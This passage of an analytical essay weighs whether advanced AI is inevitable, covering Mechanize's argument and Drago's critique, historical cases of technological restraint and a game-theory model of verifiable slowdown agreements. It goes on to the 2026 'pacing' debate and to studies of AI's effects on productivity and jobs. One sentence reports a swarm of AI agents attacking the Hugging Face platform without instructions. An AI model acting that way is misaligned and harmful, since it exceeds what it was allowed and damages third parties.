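3. AI that replaces workers entirely will offer such advantages, because it will outcompete AI that only assists them.
4. Somebody will therefore build it, and everyone else can only choose whether to hasten it or wait.

They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put up barriers, but the water still reaches the valley floor.

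Mechanize's stated aim is to automate the whole economy, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there. The founders therefore gain if engineers believe the argument, though it could still be right. Luke Drago, one of their most thorough critics, likens their view in *Technocalvinism* to John Calvin's doctrine that God has already decided who will be saved. But his company, Workshop Labs, is building a rival product, AI models that each work for one person.

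### Choosing what to build first

The history of invention supports only a weaker version of the first step, one that depends on many people continuing to look. Drago accepts that later technologies depend on earlier ones, but argues that people with the same technical knowledge can still choose what to work on first. For example, nothing about computers requires new methods of attack to come before new defences.

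Drago thinks AI came early because of such choices. Google published the transformer when it could have kept the design secret. Wealthy donors paid for OpenAI's early work without expecting a return, and the company released ChatGPT although most of its staff doubted that it would succeed. He concludes that general intelligence is now decades closer. These decisions probably brought AI forward, but a gain of decades seems unlikely, because other laboratories were already training language models and computing was getting cheaper every year.

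Drago also cites the Moon landings, which a government paid for long before any business would have. They show that people can make a technology arrive sooner. But nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972, and interest faded along with the rivalry that had motivated the trips, which is roughly what Mechanize's founders would expect.

He adds that people who truly thought their cause was inevitable would not need to recruit anyone. This is a poor objection, because someone who is sure that a railway will reach their town may still lobby for it to come sooner.

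### What people have refused

Barnett and colleagues expect readers to object that people have already refused some technologies. They reject nuclear power as a counterexample because coal, gas and hydroelectricity can do the same job. They consider nuclear weapons the true test, since no other technology can match them.

The table compares seven cases. The vaccine and gene-splicing cases come from a list in Katja Grace's 2022 essay on slowing down AI. Grace also led the surveys of AI researchers.

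| Case | Advantage forgone | Substitutes | How long restraint has lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Copies of gifted people, after decades of waiting | Ordinary reproduction and fertility treatment | About 30 years, almost everywhere |
| New nuclear power stations in the United States | Steady low-carbon electricity | Coal, gas, hydroelectricity, and later wind and solar | About 30 years without an order, from 1978 |
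| Nuclear weapons | Enormous military power | A nuclear-armed ally, or conventional forces | 56 years under a treaty, with nine countries now armed |
| Biological weapons | A cheap means of mass killing | Other weapons | 51 years under a treaty, with one huge violation |
| American controls on strong encryption | Secure communication and online trade | Weaker encryption | Mostly gone by 2000 |
| Strep A vaccines in the United States | Many lives saved | Antibiotics | 27 years, until 2006 |
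| Some gene-splicing experiments | A lead in biology | Other laboratory methods | About seven months, then safety rules |

Human cloning is the clearest case of successful restraint. Scottish researchers announced Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and Chinese researchers announced cloned monkeys in 2018, but nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person. Barnett and colleagues admit that this looks like a counterexample, but they argue that cloning would take decades or even centuries to give a country a useful advantage, so one generation of restraint shows little. They are probably right that serious rivalry has never tested the bans. But a generation would be a very long delay for AI. If people held off AGI for as long as they have held off human cloning, it would not arrive until the 2050s.

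Nuclear power is only partly a case of refusal. American utilities faced public opposition and stricter rules, but reactors had also become very expensive. France, which had little coal or gas of its own, kept building reactors and now gets about two-thirds of its electricity from them. This fits Mechanize's point that a technology is easier to give up when something else can replace it.

Drago's best reply is that people can deliberately create a substitute. Governments subsidised wind and solar power for decades when neither could compete with coal. He overstates the result when he says renewables provide close to half of all electricity, since the world figure is about a third. But renewables are now often the cheapest choice for a new power station, so fossil fuels are easier to refuse than they were in 1980.

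The history of nuclear weapons gives each side some support. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb only four years after the United States, as Barnett and colleagues would expect. But in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, and today only nine do. Sweden abandoned its programme, and South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Many countries without bombs rely on an ally that has them, so they keep some of the advantage.

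Treaties have limited who owns nuclear weapons, but no treaty prevented their invention. Limiting AGI to a few owners would likewise affect who holds power, but it would not make a forecast of AGI's arrival wrong, because AGI will exist as soon as one developer succeeds.

Encryption is Mechanize's best example of failed control. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper chip, which would have given officials a way to read protected messages. Barnett and colleagues say that the government prosecuted developers, but it investigated its best-known target, Phil Zimmermann, for three years and never charged him. The controls failed because anyone could easily copy the software across a border.

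Training a leading AI model is much harder to hide, since it takes huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Once trained, though, the model is a file that people can copy as they copied encryption software. Governments therefore have a better chance of controlling the training of new models than the spread of those that have already leaked.

Barnett and colleagues also mention Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers and emigrants got around. But some valuable techniques have spread very slowly. Mediterranean buyers had been getting silk from China for more than six hundred years before the Byzantine Empire obtained silkworms in the sixth century. This is evidence of how slowly a technique can spread, but not of refusal, because China was guarding a monopoly.

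The vaccine case shows that a great benefit is not always a competitive advantage. Strep A infections killed around half a million people a year, mostly in poor countries, while an American rule held up work on vaccines. The United States faced little outside pressure to change the rule because no country could have used such a vaccine to overpower it.

Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, argued in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that technological restraint is more common than people assume. Successful restraint is easy to miss because few historians write about technologies that nobody built. But people can also mistake an abandoned project for restraint when it was simply a bad idea.

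Drago calls Mechanize's position unfalsifiable because its founders can always say that a technology people refused cannot have offered a decisive advantage. Researchers could avoid this problem by rating each technology's advantage before checking what happened to it. Advanced AI would rate near the top because it could be useful, perhaps within months, in war and almost every industry. The historical cases therefore suggest that a permanent worldwide refusal would be very hard to maintain. Delay seems more achievable, since people have often delayed technologies for years or decades.

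### Replacing workers or assisting them

Barnett and colleagues illustrate the advantage of full automation with room cleaning. A person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time. If a robot can do the whole job, a factory can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. They think the same reasoning applies to virtually every job, and that AI that assists people will therefore eventually lose out to full automation.

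Drago argues that assistive AI could stay competitive for longer than this suggests. People threatened by automation will pay for tools that keep them employable, and they greatly outnumber the companies that want to replace them. More customers would give developers more feedback, so assistive AI could improve and get cheaper faster, much as solar panels did. A model trained on one person's knowledge might also do some tasks better than a general one.

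Part of Drago's case relied on the fact that AI agents often failed at simple tasks when he was writing. His case is weaker now that agents are far more capable. The room-cleaning example also shows why a person in the loop becomes a handicap once a machine can do everything else faster. Drago concedes that assisted workers may not be able to compete on cost forever, and suggests other ways to keep people in the economy, such as spreading ownership of AI more widely.

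Even so, full automation would spread everywhere only if its advantage outweighed laws and preferences. A country could require human judges or teachers and pay the extra cost. Suppose it grows by 2% a year while an otherwise identical rival that automates more grows by 3%. After ten years the rival's economy is only 10% larger, which the country might well tolerate. If the rival grows by 10% a year, its economy is more than twice as large after ten years and four and a half times as large after twenty. Competitive pressure on AI policy therefore depends heavily on how much full automation would raise growth, and economists disagree widely about that.

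### Will it come, and does it matter how?

If everything Barnett and colleagues say about invention and competition is true, somebody will eventually build AI that can do every job. Their conclusion that people can only hasten it or wait also requires that nobody can change the form it takes or who controls it. They don't show this, and they concede that delaying or regulating a technology "may be possible".

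Their stream analogy illustrates the gap. Engineers who can't keep water out of a valley can still decide whether it arrives through a sluice or as a flood, and whether to move the houses first.

The essay's own case for speed also works only if timing matters. Barnett and colleagues want automation soon because it could bring medical cures to billions of people now alive. If a ten-year delay would deprive that many people of cures, the choice of timing is one of the most important anyone could make. A delay could also prevent harm. Drago quotes an earlier estimate by Matthew Barnett of a one-in-three chance that wages would crash below subsistence level within twenty years. Barnett and colleagues expect welfare payments and investments to support people in that case, but governments would need time to arrange them.

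Even the claim that AI will come eventually assumes that industrial civilisation survives. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack, but a nuclear war might have set computing back by generations.

Allan Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, agrees with Mechanize about the power of competition but draws a different practical conclusion. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that people should put their effort where it will have a lasting effect, because in some places effort meets equal resistance and is largely wasted.

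One way to influence a technology's course is to develop safety measures earlier than they would otherwise appear. Dafoe's example is the seat belt, which engineers could have invented before the car. He is cautious about how often this works, because someone must identify two practical technical paths and predict which will turn out better, and both tasks are difficult. If the next practical step were obvious, a business would probably already be taking it.

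Dafoe applies the same doubt to AI safety. Researchers worried about dangerous AI helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. The method also made chatbots much more useful, so he suggests companies might have developed it about two years later anyway. He therefore favours work on problems the market will not solve in time, such as AI systems that hide what they are trying to do.

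Dafoe also thinks that if the world's governments could act together, people could use a partly reliable AI only where it was safe, which no single developer can ensure. Governments would need an agreement that competitors have reason to keep.

### When an agreement to hold back would last

A simple game shows what such an agreement requires. Two rival countries, A and B, can each hold back from building more powerful AI or race to build it. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B.

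| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 16 |
| **A races** | 16, 0 | 4, 4 |

If B holds back, A gets 16 by racing and 10 by holding back. If B races, A gets 4 by racing and nothing by holding back. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both race and get 4 each, although each would get 10 if both held back.

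Now suppose they agree to hold back and let inspectors check. A country that races in secret has a chance *p* of being caught and then pays a penalty *F*, such as losing its supply of foreign chips. If B keeps the agreement, cheating is worth 16 − *pF* to A. A therefore does better by keeping it too when

*p* × *F* > 16 − 10 = 6

With a penalty of 20, the chance of detection must be above 30% to deter cheating. The expected penalty is 4 at a 20% chance of detection, which is less than the gain from cheating, and 10 at a 50% chance, which is more.

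The agreement also depends on trust. If A expects B to race whatever happens, A would race too, because it would get 4 by racing and nothing by holding back. The same two countries could therefore both hold back or both race, depending on what each expects of the other.

Detecting a secret AI project takes time, so shorter projects are harder to deter. Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance each month of noticing a project, and the penalty for being caught is 20. If the project needs a year, they have a 72% chance of catching it, and the expected penalty is 14.4. If it needs only three months, the chance falls to 27% and the expected penalty to 5.4, which is too low to deter cheating. An agreement that works today could therefore fail later if AI made secret research much faster.

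Barnett and colleagues could reply that the prize for winning would be far larger than 16. If it were 60, the gain from cheating would be 50, and a penalty of 20 would not be enough even if detection were certain. A country with an overwhelming lead might also be too powerful to punish. This is the best version of their argument, and it is a good reason to detect cheating before it succeeds.

But racing could also harm the country that does it. If A's leaders think racing carries an additional 20% chance of a disaster that would reduce their payoff by 50, they should subtract 10 from the value of racing. That is more than the 6 they would gain by cheating in the original game, so they would hold back even without a penalty. So whether rivals can cooperate depends partly on how dangerous their leaders believe advanced AI to be.

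The history of two arms treaties fits the point about detection. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly built a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's sites, and they destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. That treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of violating it.

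According to Scientific American, Anthropic has pointed to agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model for slowing or pausing AI development. The company said that all the leading laboratories would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed down. Inspectors could monitor large data centres and the sale of advanced chips, although experiments are harder to count than missiles. Full compliance also becomes less likely as the number of participants grows. If each has an independent 95% chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is about 90% with two participants and 60% with ten.

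Mechanize's founders largely treat people's ability to coordinate as fixed. In the game, that ability depends partly on inspection methods, and better ones raise *p*. A world that could not enforce a slowdown in 2025 might therefore be able to enforce one later.

### The dispute over pacing in 2026

Many people who build AI now want such techniques. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control the systems.

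The signatories also described the prisoner's dilemma almost exactly, writing that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI development if necessary, but they did not ask for a pause. Dean Ball, one of the signatories, explained in a comment quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* that he had in mind a temporary slowdown that would still leave progress much faster than it was then.

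In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without instructions to do so. He thought even an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of a serious disaster.

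Amodei proposed three steps: companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He called the evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, so in terms of the game they would raise the chance of detection. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the leaders of the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on one Saturday.

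In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a managed pace for the most advanced models. Amodei still considered stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He therefore agrees with Mechanize that competition rules out refusing advanced AI, but not that it rules out delaying it.

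Anthropic has also slowed down a little on its own. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. It also promised that after training each model that advances the state of the art, it would wait 14 days before using that model for research on more capable ones. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

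The proposed law would go further by requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. Suppose a new generation of models normally takes 180 days to develop, and that work cannot begin until the previous generation is available to help. A 90-day wait would stretch five generations from about two and a half years to nearly four. A 14-day wait would add only 70 days in total. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep working with older models while they waited.

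David Sacks objects to much of this. He chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers and was the White House's AI czar until March 2026. In September he replied that the companies asking for a slowdown were the ones at the frontier, so they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he opposed suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also opposed an approval process that would override product liability, the law that lets people sue over harmful products.

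The following month Sacks criticised a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. He complained that it would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model, and would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). After Amodei's November essay, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026).

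Sacks has a point about the threshold. OpenAI passed it with GPT-4 in 2022, and the cost of that much computing has fallen a lot since. A fixed limit would gradually cover smaller companies, so lawmakers would have to keep raising it. He is also right to worry about cartels, because rivals who agree to produce less can protect their profits while claiming to protect the public.

His advice to slow down voluntarily is much weaker. In the game, a country that holds back while its rival races gets nothing, and a company is in a similar position. A voluntary agreement between companies might work if they could inspect one another and punish cheats, but antitrust law can make such cooperation risky, and the agreement would not bind Chinese companies.

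Other critics doubt the motives of those asking to slow down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician, told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's earlier proposal was a genuine call for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks that nothing about AI's future is inevitable and that regulation can change what companies find profitable. But he points out that Amodei's company is winning the race, and asks whether the industry should police itself. A slowdown could preserve a leader's advantage. Outside inspection and rules that apply equally to the leader would help with that, whatever Amodei's motives are.

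The events of 2026 show that an AI company can delay its work by several weeks and remain competitive. Longer delays are possible but unproven, because no company has yet held back for a year while its rivals continued, and no international agreement has tested whether American and Chinese developers would slow down together.

### Forecasts that depend on policy

Even a temporary delay can make a dated forecast wrong. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 if nobody slows it down, and a 15% chance if governments enforce a slowdown. The overall chance of AGI by that date is about 56% if a slowdown has a 10% chance of happening, and about 38% if it has a 50% chance. Two forecasters who agree on every technical question could therefore give very different forecasts if they disagree about how likely governments are to enforce a slowdown.

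A slowdown can also delay AGI by less time than the slowdown itself lasts. Suppose governments stop large training runs for two years, while cheaper chips and better algorithms continue to provide half of the usual progress. When training resumes, developers can quickly use those advances, so AGI arrives about one year later than it otherwise would have. A forecaster would need to know which activities the rules covered as well as how long they lasted.

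Forecasters cannot estimate technical progress first and add policy afterwards, because each affects the other. The July letter and Amodei's essays were responses to faster progress and to a serious incident. Rapid advances may therefore make a slowdown more likely, while a year of disappointing progress could remove the political support for one. The clearest forecasts would give separate dates for scenarios with and without a slowdown, along with the probability of each scenario.

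## Does a new capability determine what happens to society?

Knowing the correct date for AGI would not be enough to predict when or how it would transform society. A forecast of transformative AI also depends on some version of the claim that a technology, once in use, determines important features of society. Robert Heilbroner defended a limited version of that claim and was unusually specific about which features he meant.

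### What a machine fixes at work

Heilbroner thought a technology largely determines what kinds of worker a society needs and how it organises their work. The hand-mill, by which he meant late medieval technology in general, suited craftsmen who worked at home or in small workshops and varied their hours. The steam-mill needed less-skilled workers who came to the factory and worked the hours the machinery ran. It also needed more supervision, so managers took over from the master craftsman who had worked alongside his men.

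Heilbroner did not think that technology also determined the political order. The Soviet Union called itself socialist, yet its industrial technology resembled that of old-fashioned capitalism. He wrote that Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had said that the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial manager. American and Soviet steelworks both had shifts, foremen and output targets, but shareholders owned the American ones and the state owned the Soviet ones.

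A determinist could reply that the Soviet system lasted only about seventy years and fell partly because central planners could not match Western computing and consumer goods. China weakens this reply because it combines advanced industry with one-party rule.

Heilbroner was cautious even about how machines affect work. He quoted the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who criticised engineers for saying that the typewriter had brought women into offices. Japan also had women office workers, though they got practically no help from typewriters. Employers also choose machines to suit the workers they can hire and the wages they must pay, so machines partly reflect existing working relationships. Heilbroner called for "soft determinism", a phrase he took from the philosopher William James.

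His argument assumes that every technology needs workers of some kind. He expected automation to change the mix of skills and perhaps to cut working hours drastically, but AGI that could do every job would remove the need for workers. Ownership of the machines, which he thought technology left open, would then matter much more, and the features he thought technology fixed would matter much less.

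### The stirrup

In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), Lynn White argued that the stirrup produced feudalism. In his account, stirrups reached the Franks in the early eighth century, and the Frankish ruler Charles Martel then seized church land and granted it to followers who agreed to fight on horseback.

The earlier historian Heinrich Brunner thought that Martel built up his cavalry to fight Muslim invaders from Spain. White replied that the seizures of land began too early for the invaders to have prompted them, and proposed the stirrup as the cause instead.

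Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton attacked the book in a 1963 review, "Technical Determinism: The Stirrup and the Plough". They thought White had drawn large conclusions from very little evidence, and argued that the stirrup could make a new way of fighting possible without explaining why anyone adopted it. Later research weakened White's case further. Bernard Bachrach argued in 1970 that Martel had relied mainly on infantry and sieges, which would leave little for the stirrup to explain.

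White was less of a determinist than his critics suggested. He wrote in the same book that a new device "merely opens a door", an image Allan Dafoe later used, and he knew about the Anglo-Saxon exception. But if the stirrup only made feudalism possible, other factors, such as Martel's power to take land from the church, must explain most of why the Franks developed it. The Avars, horsemen from the steppe, used stirrups in central Europe before the Franks did and never developed manors. Someone in the year 700 who understood what stirrups did for a rider could not have predicted feudalism from that alone.

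### Electric factories

Electricity is a better-documented case. It changed manufacturing, but there is dispute about why it took so long. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882. According to a 1990 study by the economist Paul David, electric motors still provided less than 5% of the power driving machinery in American factories in 1899, and took about two more decades to reach half.

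A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Owners built factories several storeys high and placed machines close to the shaft. When they first bought electric motors, many replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one without stopping the rest. This required new buildings and new skills, and an owner whose steam plant still worked had little reason to scrap it. David, in a passage quoted by AEI, an American think tank, called the change "a long-delayed and far from automatic business" that gained real momentum in the United States only after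 1914–17. By then electricity from central power stations had become much cheaper.

David estimated that the spread of motors accounted for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. In *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, DeLong writes that nearly half a century passed between the dynamo and factories that took full advantage of it. He sees the same pattern in computers, which did not bring the expected surge in productivity until the late 1990s.

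A determinist can accept nearly all of this, because factories did eventually reorganise around the electric motor, much as Heilbroner would have expected. David's evidence shows that even a technology with large and fairly predictable effects can take decades to produce them.

The length of the delay also varies. In an article in its magazine, the IMF (2025) compares computing with steam and finds that computing's productivity gains were unprecedented in both speed and size. It concludes that societies have become better at using new technologies. If so, the delay for AI will probably be shorter than the electric motor's forty years.

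### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this kind of history to AI. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI's effects to be profound but to take decades. They explicitly reject technological determinism.

Their argument separates several stages that forecasts often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products. People then learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws change to suit them. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model speeds up only some stages. Narayanan used the electrified factory as an analogy when he presented the argument to the World Bank.

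A follow-up by the same authors, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), distinguishes having access to a technology from using it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. When GPT-5 began selecting the model automatically, the share of users using one rose dramatically. The example supports the claim that an available capability can go unused, but it also shows that a company can sometimes increase use quickly by changing the product.

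Other obstacles are harder to remove. The guide mentions air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the drawbacks. Better software already exists, but replacing the old system requires many organisations to agree and change together.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that AI's capabilities are easier to predict than its social effects. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose later forecasts did well on revenue and test scores, wrote a scenario called "What 2026 Looks Like". According to the guide, his predictions about the technology were remarkably accurate, but he conceded that his predictions about society were mostly wrong even about the direction of change. Few people expected so many users to treat chatbots as companions, though many had expected AI to manipulate elections.

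By November 2026 AI had become far more capable, but the central claim had not changed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but still think human and organisational change will determine how fast AI changes society. They sort opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that follow. They use "technological determinism" for the view that superintelligence will transform society by removing every bottleneck. They attribute this view to many AI executives and to some of the industry's strongest critics, who focus on slowing AI's capabilities because they think little else will help.

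Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who identify a bottleneck and don't ask how to remove it. In medicine, for example, AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials take years. If a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test, instant discovery would cut the total from twelve years to eight, and only faster testing could cut it further. Halving the length of trials would save another four years. They therefore want research into faster testing and better regulation, which would make AI's effects depend on decisions that people have not yet made.

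This position is weakest in the link between its general framework and its forecast. The claim that AI changes society only when people use it is almost a truism, and the guide admits that many readers find it nearly tautological, but the claim that the change will take decades is not a truism. The guide adds that a breakthrough announced tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of the thesis, because the thesis is about use, not capability. That is consistent, but it means that only evidence about adoption, output and jobs can test the forecast.

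### Slow scenarios can be deterministic too

A gradual scenario can still be deterministic. *Why do we need social singularity?* examines two scenarios in which AI gradually leads to disaster. Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulating until society can no longer recover from a shock. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe people slowly losing influence over the economy, culture and government as AI takes over their roles.

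Both scenarios include social institutions, but the paper objects that each harm makes the next one more likely and nobody effectively pushes back. In practice, people who lose jobs or rights may strike, vote, sue or refuse to use the technology. Governments may also respond differently, so AI could spread faster in some countries than in others. The paper suggests that the expectation of advanced AI could set off a political upheaval, which it calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives.

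This is a fair criticism of any scenario that leaves out resistance, but resistance also has to be effective. Employers give in to strikes because they need the strikers, and governments depend on citizens for labour and taxes. If AI did that work, people could lose the power to resist when they had more reason to use it. The objection is therefore strongest for the early years of a gradual scenario, while workers still have bargaining power.

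### When AI does the adapting

Electrification was slow because people had to redesign the factories, retrain the workers and persuade the owners. The case for a much faster transformation is that AGI could do much of that work itself. A company made up of AI systems would not need to retrain anyone, and its owners could copy a successful branch as easily as they copy software. Such a company could also compete with older companies without waiting for them to reorganise.

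On this view, the history of earlier technologies is a poor guide because none of them could replace the people who adapted to it. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like past technologies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that when machines replaced muscle power, people moved to work that used their brains, and asks what role human brains would have once machines replaced them too.

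Tom Davidson worked out the economic side of this argument in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. He defined explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year, which would double output in less than three years. At the recent rate of about 3%, doubling takes 23 years.

In a standard economic model in which labour earns two-thirds of income, a country that doubles its machines without adding workers increases output by only 26% (a factor of 2^(1/3)). If AI can do the workers' jobs, the country can also double its workforce by building more computers and robots, and output then doubles. Some of the extra output pays for more AI, including AI researchers, whose discoveries make every machine more productive, so growth can speed up as it continues.

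Davidson saw a precedent in the distant past. For most of history, more food allowed more people to live, and more people had more ideas, including ways to grow more food. This feedback loop accelerated growth over thousands of years. It weakened when richer families began to have fewer children, but AI could restore it because people can build computers much faster than they can raise children.

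Machines that replace workers will produce explosive growth only if they are also very cheap for what they produce, or keep getting better. Suppose a country reinvests 20% of its output in machines, and each machine produces a third of its own cost every year. Output then grows by about 7% a year, before allowing for wear. For growth to reach 20%, each machine would have to produce three times as much, and for 30% the country would also have to raise its investment to 30% of output.

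The main objection is that some essential task may stay slow. Crops take a season to grow, and a trial of whether a drug prevents dementia must wait for people to age. Other delays are political. Legislators take months over a law because they disagree, not because they read slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that self-improving AI cannot remove external limits by improving its own design.

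That reply works for legal limits only as long as people keep enforcing them. A country with strict rules could face pressure from a rival that grew several times faster, the kind of competition Dafoe describes. The reply also doesn't cover delays caused by a shortage of skilled people, because AI could end that shortage directly. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

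### From code to finished software

Programmers were among the first workers to use AI heavily, so software is the best place to see whether a large gain in one task becomes a large gain in output. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when the tools were less common, to avoid comparing adopters with people who might be using AI privately.

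One study examined three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone. Together, these tools multiplied lines of code by about 17 and raised the number of commits, or saved changes to code, by 180%. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by 50%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a "weak link" model, in which the slowest stage limits the whole process. Its main parameter is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. A simplified version with two equally important stages gives:

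*Y* = (½*W*^−3 + ½*R*^−3)^(−1/3)

Here *Y* is finished output, *W* is the speed of writing code and *R* is the speed of reviewing and releasing it. The exponent is −3 because the elasticity is 0.25, and (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3.

| Writing speed | Review and release speed | Finished output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.8 | 1 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.51 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.00 |

Raising the writing speed to 2.8 times its original level, which matches the 180% increase in commits, raises output by 24%, close to the 30% that Demirer and colleagues measured. Writing code even faster adds almost nothing, but doubling the speed of review then doubles output. If AI sped up both stages tenfold, output would also rise tenfold.

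The model therefore supports Kapoor and colleagues as long as people do the reviewing, but supports the case for rapid change if AI takes over the reviewing. The evidence so far favours Kapoor and colleagues. Autocomplete's effect on releases was about a quarter of its effect on commits, and for all three tools combined the ratio was only a sixth.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found the same bottleneck inside companies. They used records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms, from January 2021 to March 2026, and compared firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Agents increased lines of code by 30%, but Chen and Stratton found no significant rise in completed work and could rule out an increase of more than 12%. AI added work at the slow stage, code review. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the code for changes.

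Faster production would also matter little if nobody used the results. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four online stores and found a broad increase since mid-2025, but total use of new apps did not rise. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, and only the second is consistent with a temporary delay.

Neither study measures software that companies build for their own use and never sell or count as a completed task, and such software could account for much of the benefit. The data also end in early 2026, so they provide little evidence about newer agents that may need less review.

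### Jobs for young people

Employment figures can be used to test Heilbroner's narrower claim, that a technology determines what kinds of worker a society needs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. After controlling for firm-wide events, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed jobs. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The falls were concentrated in occupations where AI replaces people's work instead of assisting it, as one would expect if AI were the cause.

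*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, an August 2026 update, reported no broad loss of jobs across the economy, but a gap of 19% for young people in occupations exposed to AI, up from about 15% in July 2025. The figure compares employment in exposed and less exposed occupations with earlier trends, so it does not mean that 19% of young people lost their jobs to AI. 冷眸 (2026) explains in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* that the gap grew mainly because companies hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more.

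The update also lists reasons for caution. The gap shrinks once researchers account for education, and part of the trend began before most companies used generative AI. The gap is larger in the payroll data than in some national surveys.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked instead at unemployment, using the US government's monthly household survey. They reasoned that if AI were making first jobs harder to get, the effect should appear in summer, when graduates start looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader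 rate did not increase significantly either.

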